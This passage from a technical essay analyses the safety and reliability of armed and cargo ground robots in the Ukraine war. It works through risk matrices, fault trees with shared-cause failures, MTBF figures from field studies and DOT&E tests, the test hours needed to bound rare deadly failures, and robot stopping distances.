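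Severity and probability together give a risk level. The percentages in this table are examples from an appendix, and a programme may get approval for other definitions.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 10% or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1% to 10% | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 0.1% to 1% | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
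| Remote: one in a million to 0.1% | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: under one in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist, and training or warnings cannot move a hazard there. A lethal hazard therefore stays at Medium or above until somebody removes it.

The rating also depends on the unit of exposure, such as a mile driven, a shot fired or the whole life of a robot, so two ratings are comparable only if they use the same unit. Suppose a cargo robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a friendly soldier on each trip. Per trip, that probability is Remote and the risk is Serious. Over the life of a robot that makes 500 trips, the chance is about 4.9%, which is Probable, and the risk is High. Over the eight trips that a typical Ukrainian cargo robot might last, the chance is about 0.08%, and the risk is Serious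 again. Across 31,398 missions, Ukraine's total for October 2026, robots with the same risk per trip would kill about three friendly soldiers.

The matrix also leaves out p, the risk to soldiers if the robot stays behind. The official who signs for the risk has to weigh that separately.

### More authority for software, more checking

Failure rates for hardware come from experience with many similar parts. Software does not wear out in the same way. An error in a program causes a failure whenever the situation that triggers it comes up, and nobody may know how often that will be. According to the Department of Defense standard, the probability of a software failure "cannot be based on historical data". The standard instead requires more checking as the software's degree of control and the severity of a possible accident increase.

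The robot examples in this table are illustrations. The last column applies where an error could kill someone.

| Software control category | Example on a ground robot | Required checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: no safe way to step in | Software picks a target and fires | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to act | Software drives, but a separate sensor can cut the motors | The same as for category 1 |
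| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: a command needs completing, and there are several independent safeguards | Software aims the gun, and a human must fire it | The same, without the code analysis |
| 4. Influential: software only informs decisions | Software estimates battery range for planning | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Software logs mileage for the workshop | None |

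A programme that skips the checks for category 1 or 2 must pay for them later or ask an official to accept a High risk. Makers therefore have a good reason to argue for category 3, usually by pointing to the human operator.

That argument works only if the operator can act in time. In Mobility Engineering Tech's *Killer Robots*, Robert Testa, an engineer at the US Army's Picatinny Arsenal, said his team was aiming for a video delay of no more than 250 milliseconds on guns that fire ten rounds a second. With that delay, a gun that started firing by itself would fire two or three rounds before the operator saw it, and more before he could react. If letting go of the trigger is the only defence against a software error, the software arguably belongs in category 1 even though a human aims the gun.

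### The order of remedies

Once engineers have scored a hazard, the standard gives them five kinds of remedy, with the most effective first. For a turret that swings round to face forward whenever the power comes on, they might be:

1. Choose a design without the hazard. The turret stays where it is at power-up.
2. Alter the design to make an injury rarer or milder. A weaker motor stalls when the turret meets an arm.
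3. Add a safety device. Opening the ammunition box cuts power to the turret motor.
4. Add a warning. A buzzer sounds before the turret moves.
5. Use signs, procedures, training or protective equipment. The crew learns to stand clear at power-up.

Remedies near the bottom depend more on what people do, and those people may be exhausted and working in the dark. The standard advises against relying on the fifth kind alone for any Catastrophic or Critical hazard. Near the front, a buzzer that warns the crew about the turret could also give away their position.

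Even so, soldiers often have to rely on procedures, because somebody else designed their robot. The Department of Defense's 2021 guide recommends treating an uncrewed system as unsafe until someone has verified that it is safe, and loading and powering its weapons as late as possible. Both rules are sensible and take little effort. Design fixes can also be undone: a unit that writes its own control software, as the 92nd Assault Brigade's robot team does, could bring back the swinging turret without realising it.

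The order of remedies also gives engineers little help in deciding how strong a safeguard must be. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises the military standard for giving little guidance on which remedies suit which level of risk, and describes how engineers could use the car industry's safety standard alongside it.

### When a turret turns on its own squad

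Some robots have moved without a command, including SWORDS, an early American armed robot. But several things usually have to go wrong together for such a movement to get a soldier shot. Engineers can estimate how likely that is with a fault tree. They write the accident at the top, list its possible causes, and then list the possible causes of each of those. If any one of several rare events would be enough, their probabilities roughly add up. If all of them have to happen and they are independent, their probabilities multiply.

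For example, a remote-controlled robot might guard a squad's flank with a machine gun. It has two safeguards. An arc limiter stops the gun from firing toward the squad, and an arming relay keeps power from the trigger mechanism until the operator arms the gun. The figures are invented and apply to one mission.

| Event | Assumed probability |
|---|---|
| Turret turns towards the squad without a command | 1 in 1,000 |
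| Trigger mechanism receives a false signal to fire | 1 in 1,000 |
| Arc limiter fails | 1 in 100 |
| Arming relay fails | 1 in 100 |

The turret's 1 in 1,000 is itself a sum of 3 in 10,000 for a faulty motor controller, 5 in 10,000 for a software error and 2 in 10,000 for a damaged cable. Any one of these would turn the turret. But the squad comes under fire only if all four events in the table happen:

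10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻¹⁰

This is one in ten billion, far inside the Improbable level, so the risk is Medium.

Now suppose that the turret, the trigger and both safeguards share a power supply. On a cold morning the drive motors draw so much current that the voltage drops and the control computer restarts. The turret swings to a stored bearing, which happens to be the squad's. The arc limiter has not yet reloaded its map, the arming relay closes by default, and the trigger mechanism receives a stray signal. If the voltage drops like this on one mission in 10,000, and one drop in ten ends with the gun firing at the squad, the total becomes

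10⁻¹⁰ + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻¹) ≈ 10⁻⁵

The accident is now about 100,000 times more likely than the first calculation suggested. This raises its probability category from Improbable to Remote and its risk level from Medium to Serious.

Adding another safeguard on the same power supply would hardly help. If it failed one time in 100, it would cut the first term to 10⁻¹², but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. Giving the arc limiter its own battery and processor would help much more. A voltage drop would then lead to a shooting only if the limiter also failed separately, which would lower the probability to about 10⁻⁷.

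Software can also be a shared cause of failure. If the aiming program and the arc limiter read the turret's angle from the same module, an error of 90 degrees could point the gun at the squad while the limiter registers a clear field of fire. An intruder with the operator's full access is worse, because he can turn the turret, arm the gun, redraw the limits and fire. This risk has no meaningful failure rate, since an attacker who finds a method that works will use it again. A steel stop that keeps the turret from turning far enough to aim at the squad would still work, because no radio command can move it.

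The tree also has to match how soldiers use the robot. In a firefight the operator has armed the gun, so the relay is already closed and offers no protection. The probability that it is closed rises from 1 in 100 to 1, which raises the tree's result from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ even without a shared cause.

The 2021 guide tells designers to minimise shared causes that lead to High or Serious risks. Such causes can affect how an appendix to the Department of Defense standard rates software defects that could kill. A defect is Low risk if three independent interlocks or human actions remain to prevent a death, Medium if two remain, Serious if one remains and High if none remain. A defect that turned the turret and sent the false signal would be Medium if both safeguards were independent, but High if it also disabled them.

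### Software that learns from examples

The fault tree gave a software error a probability of 5 in 10,000, which is only a guess by the standard's own reasoning. The guess is even less reliable for learned software, which engineers train on examples instead of writing every rule. Such software might pick out a track or recognise a person in a camera image.

Reading the code is less useful for a learned system, because most of its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training. Testers can count errors in a trial, but the error rate may differ in other conditions. The Department of Defense's 2021 guide lists differences between training data and real missions as a concern. It also warns that software that keeps learning after its tests invalidates them and may create new states that the safety analysis never covered. Engineers cannot safely multiply the error rates of two learned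 systems to estimate how often both will fail, because systems trained on similar pictures may both miss the same soldier under a camouflage net.

Defenders of the method can reply that it does not need a failure rate for learned software if that software has little authority. The 2021 guide proposes "deterministic checkpoints", where a human or simpler, fully testable software reviews the learned software's planned actions and can step in. An assessor can then assume that the learned software will fail and check whether the rest of the system is good enough.

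Suppose learned software aims the turret's gun and is certain to point it at the squad eventually. If the other three events are independent, the probability of a shooting is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁷, which is still Improbable. If the software also controls firing and gets that wrong too, only the two safeguards remain, and the probability is 10⁻⁴. Once the operator has armed the gun, only the arc limiter is left, and the probability is 1 in 100, which is Probable and makes the risk High. The reply is therefore convincing for software that only aims, but much weaker for software that also fires.

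*Prävention und Beseitigung von Fehlerursachen im Kontext von unbemannten Fahrzeugen* (Schnakenbeck, Sieber and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar approach to driving. Before a mission, a program checks the plan for conflicts, such as two vehicles heading for the same place at the same time. During the mission, a simple rule predicts where the ground robot is about to be. If that position is inside a forbidden area, the robot has to react before it gets there.

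The rule is easy to test, but it works only if the robot can locate the forbidden area, which is harder for a moving squad than for a fixed minefield. If the robot finds the squad with the same learned camera software that steers it, one mistake can make both the steering and the check fail. Radio beacons on the soldiers would make the check more independent of that software, but the enemy might be able to trace the signals.

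Engineers are trying other ways to find hazards. NCMS, an American manufacturing consortium, describes a project with the US Army to improve the safety analysis of prototype robotic vehicles. Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, in *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, apply System-Theoretic Process Analysis to drones that share one operator. Analysts using this method examine each command to identify when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it or give it at the wrong time. They can therefore find accidents in which every part works as designed, such as a robot that obeys its lost-link setting and strands a casualty. But the method does not produce a probability, so h still has to be estimated from tests and accident records.

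## Measuring how often robots fail, and how much testing is enough

Engineers often measure a machine's reliability by its mean time between failures (MTBF), which is its operating hours divided by its number of failures. A robot that fails five times in 40 hours has an MTBF of 8 hours. The result can differ greatly depending on how people count the failures and the hours.

### What counts as a failure

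Suppose a cargo robot runs for 40 hours in a week. Its video freezes for a few seconds seven times, it throws a track once, a motor controller burns out once, and the operator drives it into a ditch once. If a tester counts all ten events, the mean time between failures (MTBF) is 4 hours. Counting only the three that ended a mission gives about 13 hours. The maker may object that the ditch was the operator's fault, and excluding it raises the MTBF to 20 hours.

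Results from real studies vary about as much. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004), a thesis covering 13 studies of robots in urban combat and search and rescue, gives mean times between failures of 6 to 20 hours, depending on what counted as a failure. Carlson looked at human failures as well as physical ones, and an assessor should too, because soldiers may have to recover a robot from a ditch whether human error or a physical failure put it there.

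*E-IBCT SUGV*, a report on a small scouting robot by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), counts system aborts, which make the robot unusable, separately from "effective function failures", which only degrade its performance. Crewed vehicles are also judged on more than one kind of failure. Defense Daily describes an Oshkosh truck with separate requirements for the miles between operational mission failures, hardware mission failures and essential function failures. The truck met some of its eight requirements and missed others.

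An assessor most needs q, the chance that the robot fails and soldiers have to go after all, but none of these counts gives it directly. Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou (2022), in *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, call a failure field-repairable if people can deal with it without removing the robot from where it is working. That includes both an operator restarting a frozen program from a basement and a mechanic refitting a track beside the robot, where there may be a drone overhead. The assessor therefore has to find out how many failures brought a person out to the robot.

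For self-driving robots, testers must also decide whether an operator taking over from the software counts as a failure. On the Lava regiment's supply run in Ukraine, the operator drove 1.4 km of a route of about 20 km. The run may have included several failures if takeovers count, but it had none if only a failure to arrive counts.

People can disagree just as much about which hours to count. A robot may drive for one hour a day and wait, switched on, for the other 23. If it fails once in every 8 hours of driving, its mean time between failures (MTBF) is 8 hours by driving time and 192 hours by the clock. Even specialists may mix the two up. In *Results of the Survey Failures in Robotics and Intelligent Systems*, Wienke and Wrede (2017) asked robotics researchers for the MTBF of their systems. Some answered in minutes or a few hours, others in days or weeks, with few in between. Wienke and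 Wrede suspected that some people had included idle time despite the instruction not to, but had no data to check this.

A function that soldiers rarely use also has little chance to fail during a test. When American soldiers tried the small scouting robot in 2010, they set up the equipment for sharing its pictures over the network on only 4 of 35 taskings, because setup took too long. They sent one picture in the whole test. The robot's MTBF was therefore not evidence that picture-sharing worked.

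### From an MTBF to a mission

Two formulas turn an MTBF into something a commander can use. The first gives availability, the share of the time that a robot is fit for work:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + repair time)

With a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 8 hours and repairs that take 2 hours, a robot is available 80% of the time. If the unit has to wait four days for a part, availability falls to 8%. Repair time therefore has to include the wait for parts, which depends more on the supply system than on the robot.

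The other formula gives mission reliability, the probability that a robot runs for t hours without failing:

R(t) = exp(−t/MTBF)

The exponential formula comes from dividing the mission into many short steps. In each step, the robot has the same small chance of failing, equal to the length of the step divided by the MTBF. Multiplying together the chances of surviving each step gives the chance of surviving the whole mission.

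A robot with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 8 hours completes a 4-hour mission with probability exp(−0.5), or about 61%. If a plan needs all four of its robots to finish, the probability of success is exp(−2), or about 14%. If it needs only one of the four to finish, the probability is about 98%. Units in Ukraine that send one robot after another use this redundancy, although enemy fire, which an MTBF normally leaves out, lowers the odds.

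| MTBF | One robot completes 4 hours | Four robots all complete 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 61% | 14% |
| 20 hours | 82% | 45% |
| 42 hours | 91% | 68% |
| 178 hours | 98% | 91% |

Longer missions require a much higher mean time between failures (MTBF). The Droid TW 12.7 that held a Ukrainian position for 45 days went 48 hours between services. To have a 90% chance of running for 48 hours without a failure, a robot needs an MTBF of about 456 hours. A robot with an MTBF of 48 hours would complete only 37% of such periods without a failure.

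The exponential formula holds only if the failure rate is constant, so that a robot in its 200th hour is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. Machines often fail more when they are new, because of loose connectors and bad solder joints, and again when tracks and bearings wear out. A Ukrainian robot that lasts seven or eight trips may never wear out, but it will spend much of its life in this early period.

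Ground and weather also change the failure rate. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu, 2005) extended mean time to failure to account for operating conditions, and used it to predict whether a robot would complete its tasks. As an invented example, suppose a robot has an MTBF of 40 hours on a dry track and 4 hours in deep mud. On a mission with three hours of track and one of mud, the exponent is 3/40 + 1/4, or 0.325, and the robot finishes 72% of the time. Four hours of track would give 90%, and four hours of mud 37%. A single MTBF for this robot would be misleading without a description of the route.

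### The field studies of 2003 to 2005

The best-known public failure rates for ground robots come from Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy at the University of South Florida. The rates are more than twenty years old and describe machines that armies have largely replaced, so they cannot be used as the failure rate of a robot on sale today.

Carlson and Murphy (2003), in *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, logged the failures of 13 robots, covering seven models from three manufacturers, over two years. The mean time between failures (MTBF) averaged 8 hours, and the robots were available for use less than 50% of the time. Among the field robots, the vehicle itself caused the most failures, at 42%, and the control system caused 29%.

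A year later, *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) covered three years of data on 15 robots. The MTBF had risen to 24 hours, but availability was still only 54%. By the availability formula, a failure put a robot out of action for about 20 hours on average. The robots failed a third as often as before, but their operators got little extra use out of them because repairs took so long.

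Carlson and Murphy combined ten studies covering 15 robot models in *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (2005). One study covered the search for survivors at the World Trade Center, one was their own log of 13 robots, and the other eight were field tests by an office at Fort Leonard Wood, an Army base in Missouri. The mean time between failures (MTBF) ranged from 6 to 20 hours. One of the tests recorded 35 failures in 32 days.

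The causes differed from study to study. In one, half of the failures were in the effectors, the parts that move the robot or handle objects. In another, 54% were in the control system. Common problems included short radio range, too little bandwidth for video, and designs that suited only a narrow range of conditions. Crews in Ukraine still encounter the first two.

Carlson also reported that in two of the studies, people could repair two-thirds of the failures in the field. In another study, 94% of failures stopped the robot's task until someone repaired the robot. The 94% figure is more worrying if a robot gets stuck halfway to a dugout, because even a five-minute repair may require a person to be there.

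Carlson and colleagues warned that their averages did not reliably predict future failures, because the times between failures and the repair times varied so widely. Pooling different models makes an average even less reliable. Suppose two models run for the same number of hours, one with an MTBF of 4 hours and the other with an MTBF of 100. Their combined MTBF is 7.7 hours, and the formula then gives either model about a 59% chance of completing a 4-hour mission. The true chances are 37% for the first model and 96% for the second. Ukraine has hundreds of models, so a national MTBF would have the same defect even if somebody calculated it.

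### What official tests have measured since

The most useful official results concern the SUGV, a small robot made by iRobot that soldiers carried on their backs and sent into buildings or up to suspected bombs. It was part of a package of new equipment for American infantry brigades. After soldiers tried the package at Fort Bliss, Texas, in 2009, DOT&E's *Early Infantry Brigade Combat Team (E-IBCT)* concluded that none of the equipment was ready for combat and that the SUGV was "falling well short" of its reliability requirement.

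The Army and its contractors then responded to the failures with 160 corrective actions across the package, including 86 design changes, according to Defense Media Network's *The Army's Way Ahead*. The SUGV got new software, stiffer flippers (the small arms that help it climb), better circuit boards, a new laser rangefinder and a new camera. In July 2010 the contractor and the government ran a developmental test at White Sands, New Mexico. In September an infantry battalion used the equipment there in three 96-hour scenarios.

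The table compares the results with the requirements. It also covers two other parts of the package, a small drone and a kit of radios and computers for a vehicle, because they went through the same programme and performed worse.

| System and test | Type of failure | Hours required between failures | Hours achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUGV, developmental test, 2010 | System abort | 42 | 339 |
| SUGV, developmental test, 2010 | Lesser failure | 21 | 117 |
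| SUGV, test with soldiers, 2010 | System abort | 42 | 178 |
| SUGV, test with soldiers, 2010 | Lesser failure | 21 | 178 |
| Small drone, developmental test, 2010 | System abort | 23 | 107 |
| Small drone, test with soldiers, 2010 | System abort | 23 | 3.11 |
| Radio and computer kit, 2010 | System abort | 112 | 79 |
| Radio and computer kit, 2010 | Lesser failure | 37 | 31 |

The SUGV passed easily, but its time between aborts fell by almost half once soldiers used it. DOT&E found a far larger drop for the drone, which comfortably passed its developmental test with 107 hours between failures but averaged about three with soldiers. DOT&E explains that developmental results tend to look better because operational tests are generally more complex and demanding. The two drops, almost half and 97%, are too different to provide a standard discount, so an assessor who has only the maker's or the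 developers' figure should treat the failure rate with soldiers as unknown.

The SUGV's MTBF of 178 hours is also less certain than it looks, because DOT&E gives neither the total operating hours nor the number of failures. If the robot had one abort in 178 hours, its true MTBF could be as low as 38 hours at 95% confidence, which is below the requirement. Two aborts in 356 hours would give the same MTBF but raise the lower limit to 57 hours, which would meet the requirement. Judging an MTBF therefore requires both the operating hours and the number of failures.

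DOT&E still wanted a longer radio range and suggested a tether, partly for retrieving the robot from confined spaces. A tether would do little to improve the mean time between failures, but it would sometimes save a soldier from having to crawl in to recover a failed robot.

Comparable figures for the robots that armies are buying now are hard to find. *Army Reserve researchers conduct comprehensive study to shape next generation robotic mule* (An, 2026) describes a study of the US Army's SMET cargo robot, conducted from May to October 2025. The researchers contacted every unit that had one and combined 80 responses into 48 company-level sets. They asked soldiers what they found useful and what they wanted improved, and the answers will help the Army write requirements for the next version. The article gives no failure rate, and one can't be calculated from soldiers' opinions unless someone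 also logged the robots' operating hours.

European trials mostly compare robots with each other. Shephard Media's *Uncrewed ground vehicles put to the test as NATO eyes autonomous shift* (2026) reports that a robot from Diehl Defence won the Mule trial at the European Land Robot Trial in June 2026, for the second year running. The German armed forces set up the five-day event. The win is good evidence that the robot beat its rivals on that course, but even a robot that ran eight hours a day for all five days without a fault would have shown only that its mean time between failures (MTBF) was probably above 13 hours.

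| Robots in current use | Published evidence | Requirement and result in hours between failures |
|---|---|---|
| US Army SMET cargo robot | Survey of units, 2025 | None found |
| Entrants in the European Land Robot Trial | Rankings, 2026 | None found |
| Ukrainian cargo and armed robots | Mission totals, 2026 | None found |

The Ukrainian evidence covers many missions but doesn't show how often robots fail. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* ranks units by their points for completed missions, which again leaves out the failures. An assessor could reasonably ask the ministry for the results of Brave1's trials.

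Crewed vehicles break down too, so they are a useful benchmark for robots. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), a report by the US Congress's auditors on 18 types of Army and Marine Corps vehicle, found that none of the Army types met its goal of being available 90% of the time in the 2024 financial year. Still, the best crewed vehicles are much more reliable than any ground robot cited above. An official told Defense Daily that the Oshkosh truck averaged 16,000 miles between operational mission failures, against a requirement of 2,400. At 20 miles an hour, 16,000 miles would take 800 hours. The public version of the test report blacks out the performance data, so outsiders can't check the official's figure.

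### Why testing alone cannot rule out a rare death

A robot's mean time between failures (MTBF) mostly reflects faults such as thrown tracks and dead electronics. Failures that kill a friendly soldier should be thousands of times rarer, so a test can easily end before one happens.

Suppose that a deadly failure happens once every T hours on average. The probability of seeing none in a test of H hours is exp(−H/T), which falls to 5% when H is about 3T. So if testers run a robot for 3T hours and see no deadly failure, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in T hours. To show a rate below one in 10,000 hours, they need 30,000 hours without a deadly failure. Ten robots running eight hours every day would take 375 days.

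If one event happens, the same claim needs about 47,000 hours in total. A robot with a true rate of one event in 20,000 hours, twice as good as the testers need, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 hours without an event. For a 90% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about one in 285,000 hours.

Army Times' *Robot truck convoys?* (2021) reports that soldiers at Fort Polk, Louisiana, had ridden along with the Army's self-driving trucks for at least 2,000 unmanned miles, typically with one crewed truck leading nine others. If those miles included no serious accident, they would show a serious-accident rate below one in about 670 miles. According to Truckinginfo, Lockheed Martin had claimed over 55,000 test miles for an earlier self-driving kit, which on the same assumption would show a rate below one in about 18,000 miles.

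For some uses, testing can still be enough. The earlier examples set limits on h, the chance that a robot injures someone on its own side during one mission. For each limit, the table gives the number of missions a robot must complete without such an injury to show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit.

| Situation | h must stay below | Injury-free missions needed | Time for ten robots, one mission a day each |
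|---|---|---|---|
| Supply run under drone attack, 2% risk on foot | 1.4% | 214 | 3 weeks |
| Walking with a squad, cutting its risk from 2% to 1.8% | 0.2% | 1,500 | 5 months |
| Supply run with a 0.1% risk on foot | 0.07% | 4,300 | 14 months |
| "Improbable" in the US military's safety standard | One in a million | 3 million | 820 years |

A short trial could therefore justify using a cargo robot on the most dangerous roads in Ukraine, but no trial could show that an armed robot almost never shoots its own squad. Test missions also count only if people stand as close to the robot, and for as long, as soldiers will in service. A thousand runs across an empty range help estimate q but provide almost no evidence about h. Testers cannot ask anyone to stand in front of a loaded gun, but they can use dummies and blank ammunition and count how often the muzzle points at a dummy.

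Splitting the test hours between different conditions leaves even less evidence about each one. In DOT&E's *FY 2018 Annual Report* (2018), director Robert Behler described testing weapons across the range of conditions troops are likely to meet in combat. If testers split 30,000 hours equally between six conditions, such as snow, dust and darkness, each gets 5,000. If no events occur, those hours show a rate below one in about 1,700 hours for each condition taken separately. The original claim of a rate below one in 10,000 hours holds only for soldiers who meet the same mix of conditions.

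Engineers can get around part of the problem by separately testing the events that lead to an accident. In the earlier example of a robot guarding a squad's flank, four things had to go wrong before the squad came under fire. Nobody could run the 30 billion missions needed to confirm the combined probability of one in ten billion. But 300 tests of the arc limiter without a failure would support its assumed failure rate of one in 100, and 3,000 missions without a turret failure would support the turret's assumed rate of one in 1,000. Multiplying the four probabilities is still valid only if the events are independent.

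Testers can challenge that assumption by causing faults on purpose. In the same example, a voltage drop happened on one mission in 10,000, and one drop in ten ended with the gun firing at the squad. Waiting for this accident by chance could take 300,000 missions. If testers forced 30 voltage drops on a bench, with no ammunition in the gun, they would have a 96% chance of seeing the failure at least once. They would first have to think of the voltage drop, so the bench test depends on a good hazard list.

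### What a software update does to old evidence

Test hours measure the safety of the version of the robot that was tested. If an update changes how the turret chooses its bearing, 30,000 safe hours with the old program do not show that the new one is safe, because a single wrong sign in the new code could point the gun backwards every time.

If every change to a robot invalidated all earlier test evidence, some makers could never collect enough. Frontline Robotics says it changes its products up to 20 times a month, or about once every day and a half. Ten robots working eight hours a day would log about 120 hours between changes. Even if no deadly failure occurred in that time, the test would show only that such failures happen less than once every 40 hours, a limit too weak to be useful for a weapon.

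Discarding all earlier test evidence after a change is too strict, however. A new camera bracket does not affect the brakes, and a change to the map display should not affect the arming relay. Old evidence about a hazard remains valid if engineers can show that the change could not have affected any part involved in it. This is easier if the designers kept those parts separate from the start. Tests of a steel stop remain valid after any software change. Tests of an arc limiter with its own battery, processor and program also remain valid when the maker rewrites the driving software, provided that the maker has not changed the limiter or what it connects to.

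Such an argument is much harder to make when everything runs on one computer. Two programs can share memory or processor time, so a slow new video feature might delay the stop command. Retraining learned software may alter millions of numbers at once, and engineers cannot identify the few that changed how the robot recognises a kneeling soldier. It is safest to assume that the old error rate no longer applies.

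After each software update, testers can rerun a fixed set of earlier tests, including every situation that once caused a failure. This practice, called regression testing, is good at catching old errors that return but much worse at catching new ones, because nobody has written tests for them. The assessor should also find out which software version each robot is running, since a unit that writes its own software may be using a version no tester has seen.

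An army can also change its supplier. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the US Army wound down its own development of self-driving convoy trucks and turned to commercial kits. The Army learned how soldiers use such convoys from the miles driven at Fort Polk, but those miles don't measure how often another company's software fails.

### Growth, simulation and field data

Engineers call it reliability growth when repeated testing and fixing makes a machine fail less often. This growth was uneven in the American brigade equipment. According to DOT&E, the radio and computer kit improved from 33 hours between system aborts in 2009 to 79 in 2010, still short of the required 112. The drone improved from 1.5 hours in 2009 to 3.11 with soldiers in 2010, but it needed 23. The programme had concentrated on fixing aborts, and only two of the five systems met their requirements for lesser failures.

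Removing failures from the record once engineers have fixed them can overstate a robot's reliability, because a fix may not prevent every repeat. A robot that fails ten times in 80 hours has a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 8 hours. If engineers fix the causes of five of those failures and remove all five from the record, the calculated MTBF rises to 16 hours. But if each fix prevents only 70% of repeats, the expected number of failures in another 80 hours is 6.5, and the MTBF is about 12 hours. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers can measure the actual MTBF only by testing the robot again.

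Simulation produces test hours much faster than field trials. A thousand simulated robots can log 30,000 hours in 30 hours. They can lose the link at every point on a route, or meet a soldier stepping out from behind every wall, without risk to anyone. Simulation is good at finding errors in the software's logic, because the software behaves in the simulator much as it does on the robot. It is less good at finding failures caused by mud, damaged cables and tired crews, because a simulated robot can fail only in ways that somebody has put into the model. Before counting simulated hours as evidence, an assessor should check that the simulator correctly predicted failures in real tests.

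Real tests can also measure more than breakdowns. Ramesh and colleagues tried out five indicators of trouble while the robot runs, both in simulation and on a real robot, including slow progress towards the goal, sudden jolts, and wheels that turn while the robot stays put. Logging these signs lets testers learn from the many hours in which nothing breaks. The five indicators would not reveal a turret fault, but testers could add one for any turret movement that does not match a command.

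Only field use is likely to produce enough hours with soldiers in real conditions. ArmyInform's *Machines Instead of People* (2026) reports that Ukraine signed contracts for more than 22,000 ground robots in the first months of 2026. If they were all the same model and ran the same software, they could log the 30,000 hours required by the calculation above in less than an hour and a half each. The Lowy Institute's example of a heavily used TERMIT averaged about five hours a sortie. If all missions averaged that long, Ukraine's 31,398 missions in October would total more than 150,000 hours, five times the requirement.

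Few of those hours would count towards any one robot's safety case, since they cover many models and versions. Mission totals also don't show who was near the robot. A usable record would list, for each time a robot set out, the model, the software version, the hours run, the conditions, every failure and how close people came. *System-Level Testing and Evaluation Plan for Field Robots* (Norris and Patterson, 2019) noted that larger field robots had no general testing standard, and recommended logging the terrain, weather, satellite-navigation quality, anything unusual, the commands sent to the robot and what it did. A brigade under fire will not record all of this by hand, but the robot's computer could save much of it.

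The record should also include robots that never failed. If ten robots run for a total of 200 hours, four break down and the enemy destroys the other six, the mean time between failures (MTBF) is 50 hours. An analyst who counts only the four that broke down will get a much lower figure. An analyst who excludes those four because their crews abandoned them will record no failures.

Missing accident reports are the largest source of error in an estimate of h. If crews report only half of the injuries from their own robots, an army needs twice as many hours without a reported injury to support the same claim. If they report one in ten, it needs 300,000 hours instead of 30,000. An army can reduce the hours it needs by making it easy for soldiers to report that a robot moved without a command, and by not punishing those who do.

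## Keeping a moving robot from hitting soldiers

A cargo robot can run over a soldier even when all its parts are working. For it to stop in time, a person or a program has to notice him and decide to brake, the command has to reach the brakes, and the brakes have to stop the robot on whatever ground it is crossing. Each step takes time, and the robot keeps moving throughout.

### Stopping distance

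The distance a robot travels before it stops is

d = v·t + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t is the time between the soldier coming into view and the brakes taking hold, and a is the rate at which the brakes slow the robot. The first term is the distance covered before braking starts, and the second is the distance covered during braking.

For a remote-controlled robot, t might be 1.5 seconds: 0.25 for the video to reach the operator, 0.8 for him to react, 0.25 for his command to travel back and 0.2 for the brakes to engage. These times and the braking rate of 3 m/s² used here are assumptions. At 15 km/h, the robot travels 6.3 metres before the brakes engage and 2.9 metres afterwards, a total of about 9 metres. At 30 km/h, the total is about 24 metres, because doubling the speed doubles the distance travelled before the brakes engage and quadruples the distance travelled afterwards.

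| Speed | Software, 0.5 s | Operator, 1.5 s | Operator on a slow link, 3 s | Operator, 1.5 s, in mud (1.5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 1.0 m | 2.4 m | 4.5 m | 2.7 m |
| 15 km/h | 5.0 m | 9.1 m | 15.4 m | 12.0 m |
| 30 km/h | 15.7 m | 24.1 m | 36.6 m | 35.6 m |

Ukraine's robots typically travel at up to 15 km/h, according to War on the Rocks. When an operator stops a robot at that speed, it covers most of the stopping distance before the brakes engage. Doubling the braking force would shorten the stop by 1.4 metres, while halving the delay before braking would shorten it by 3.1 metres.

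The formula also gives a speed limit. If tall grass hides a prone soldier until the robot is 5 metres away, an operator with a delay of 1.5 seconds can drive at no more than about 9 km/h. At 2 metres, the limit is about 4 km/h. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025), which describes an orchard robot, reports that slowing down near people also gives the control system time to process more sensor data before the robot reaches them. A robot cannot slow down for people it has not detected, but its operator can set a low speed limit around every known friendly position.

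A moving robot sometimes has no room to stop before it hits a soldier. A soldier who runs at 3 m/s out of a trench 2 metres from the track is in front of the robot in 0.7 seconds. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) models a similar danger on a strawberry farm, where the risk is highest when a person approaches from the side while the robot is moving between rows. A tracked robot that turns on the spot can also hit someone beside it. If it is 2 metres long and 1.2 metres wide, its corners swing out 57 cm beyond its sides, far enough to catch the leg of a soldier walking next to it.

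### What the remote operator can see

The operator sees through cameras that may sit below a standing man's eye level, so grass he could see over on foot can block his view. The video also lags, and with a delay of 0.25 seconds, a robot moving at 15 km/h is about a metre ahead of where the screen shows it. If the link weakens, the video may lose resolution or skip frames, and a soldier in camouflage is one of the first things to become hard to see.

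If an aerial drone helps guide the robot, the drone's pilot can spot a soldier beyond the next bend, though not under trees or a camouflage net. The pilot then has to warn the robot's operator, and if that takes two seconds, a robot moving at 15 km/h travels another 8 metres. An operator watching several robots may take longer to react.

### Why software misses soldiers

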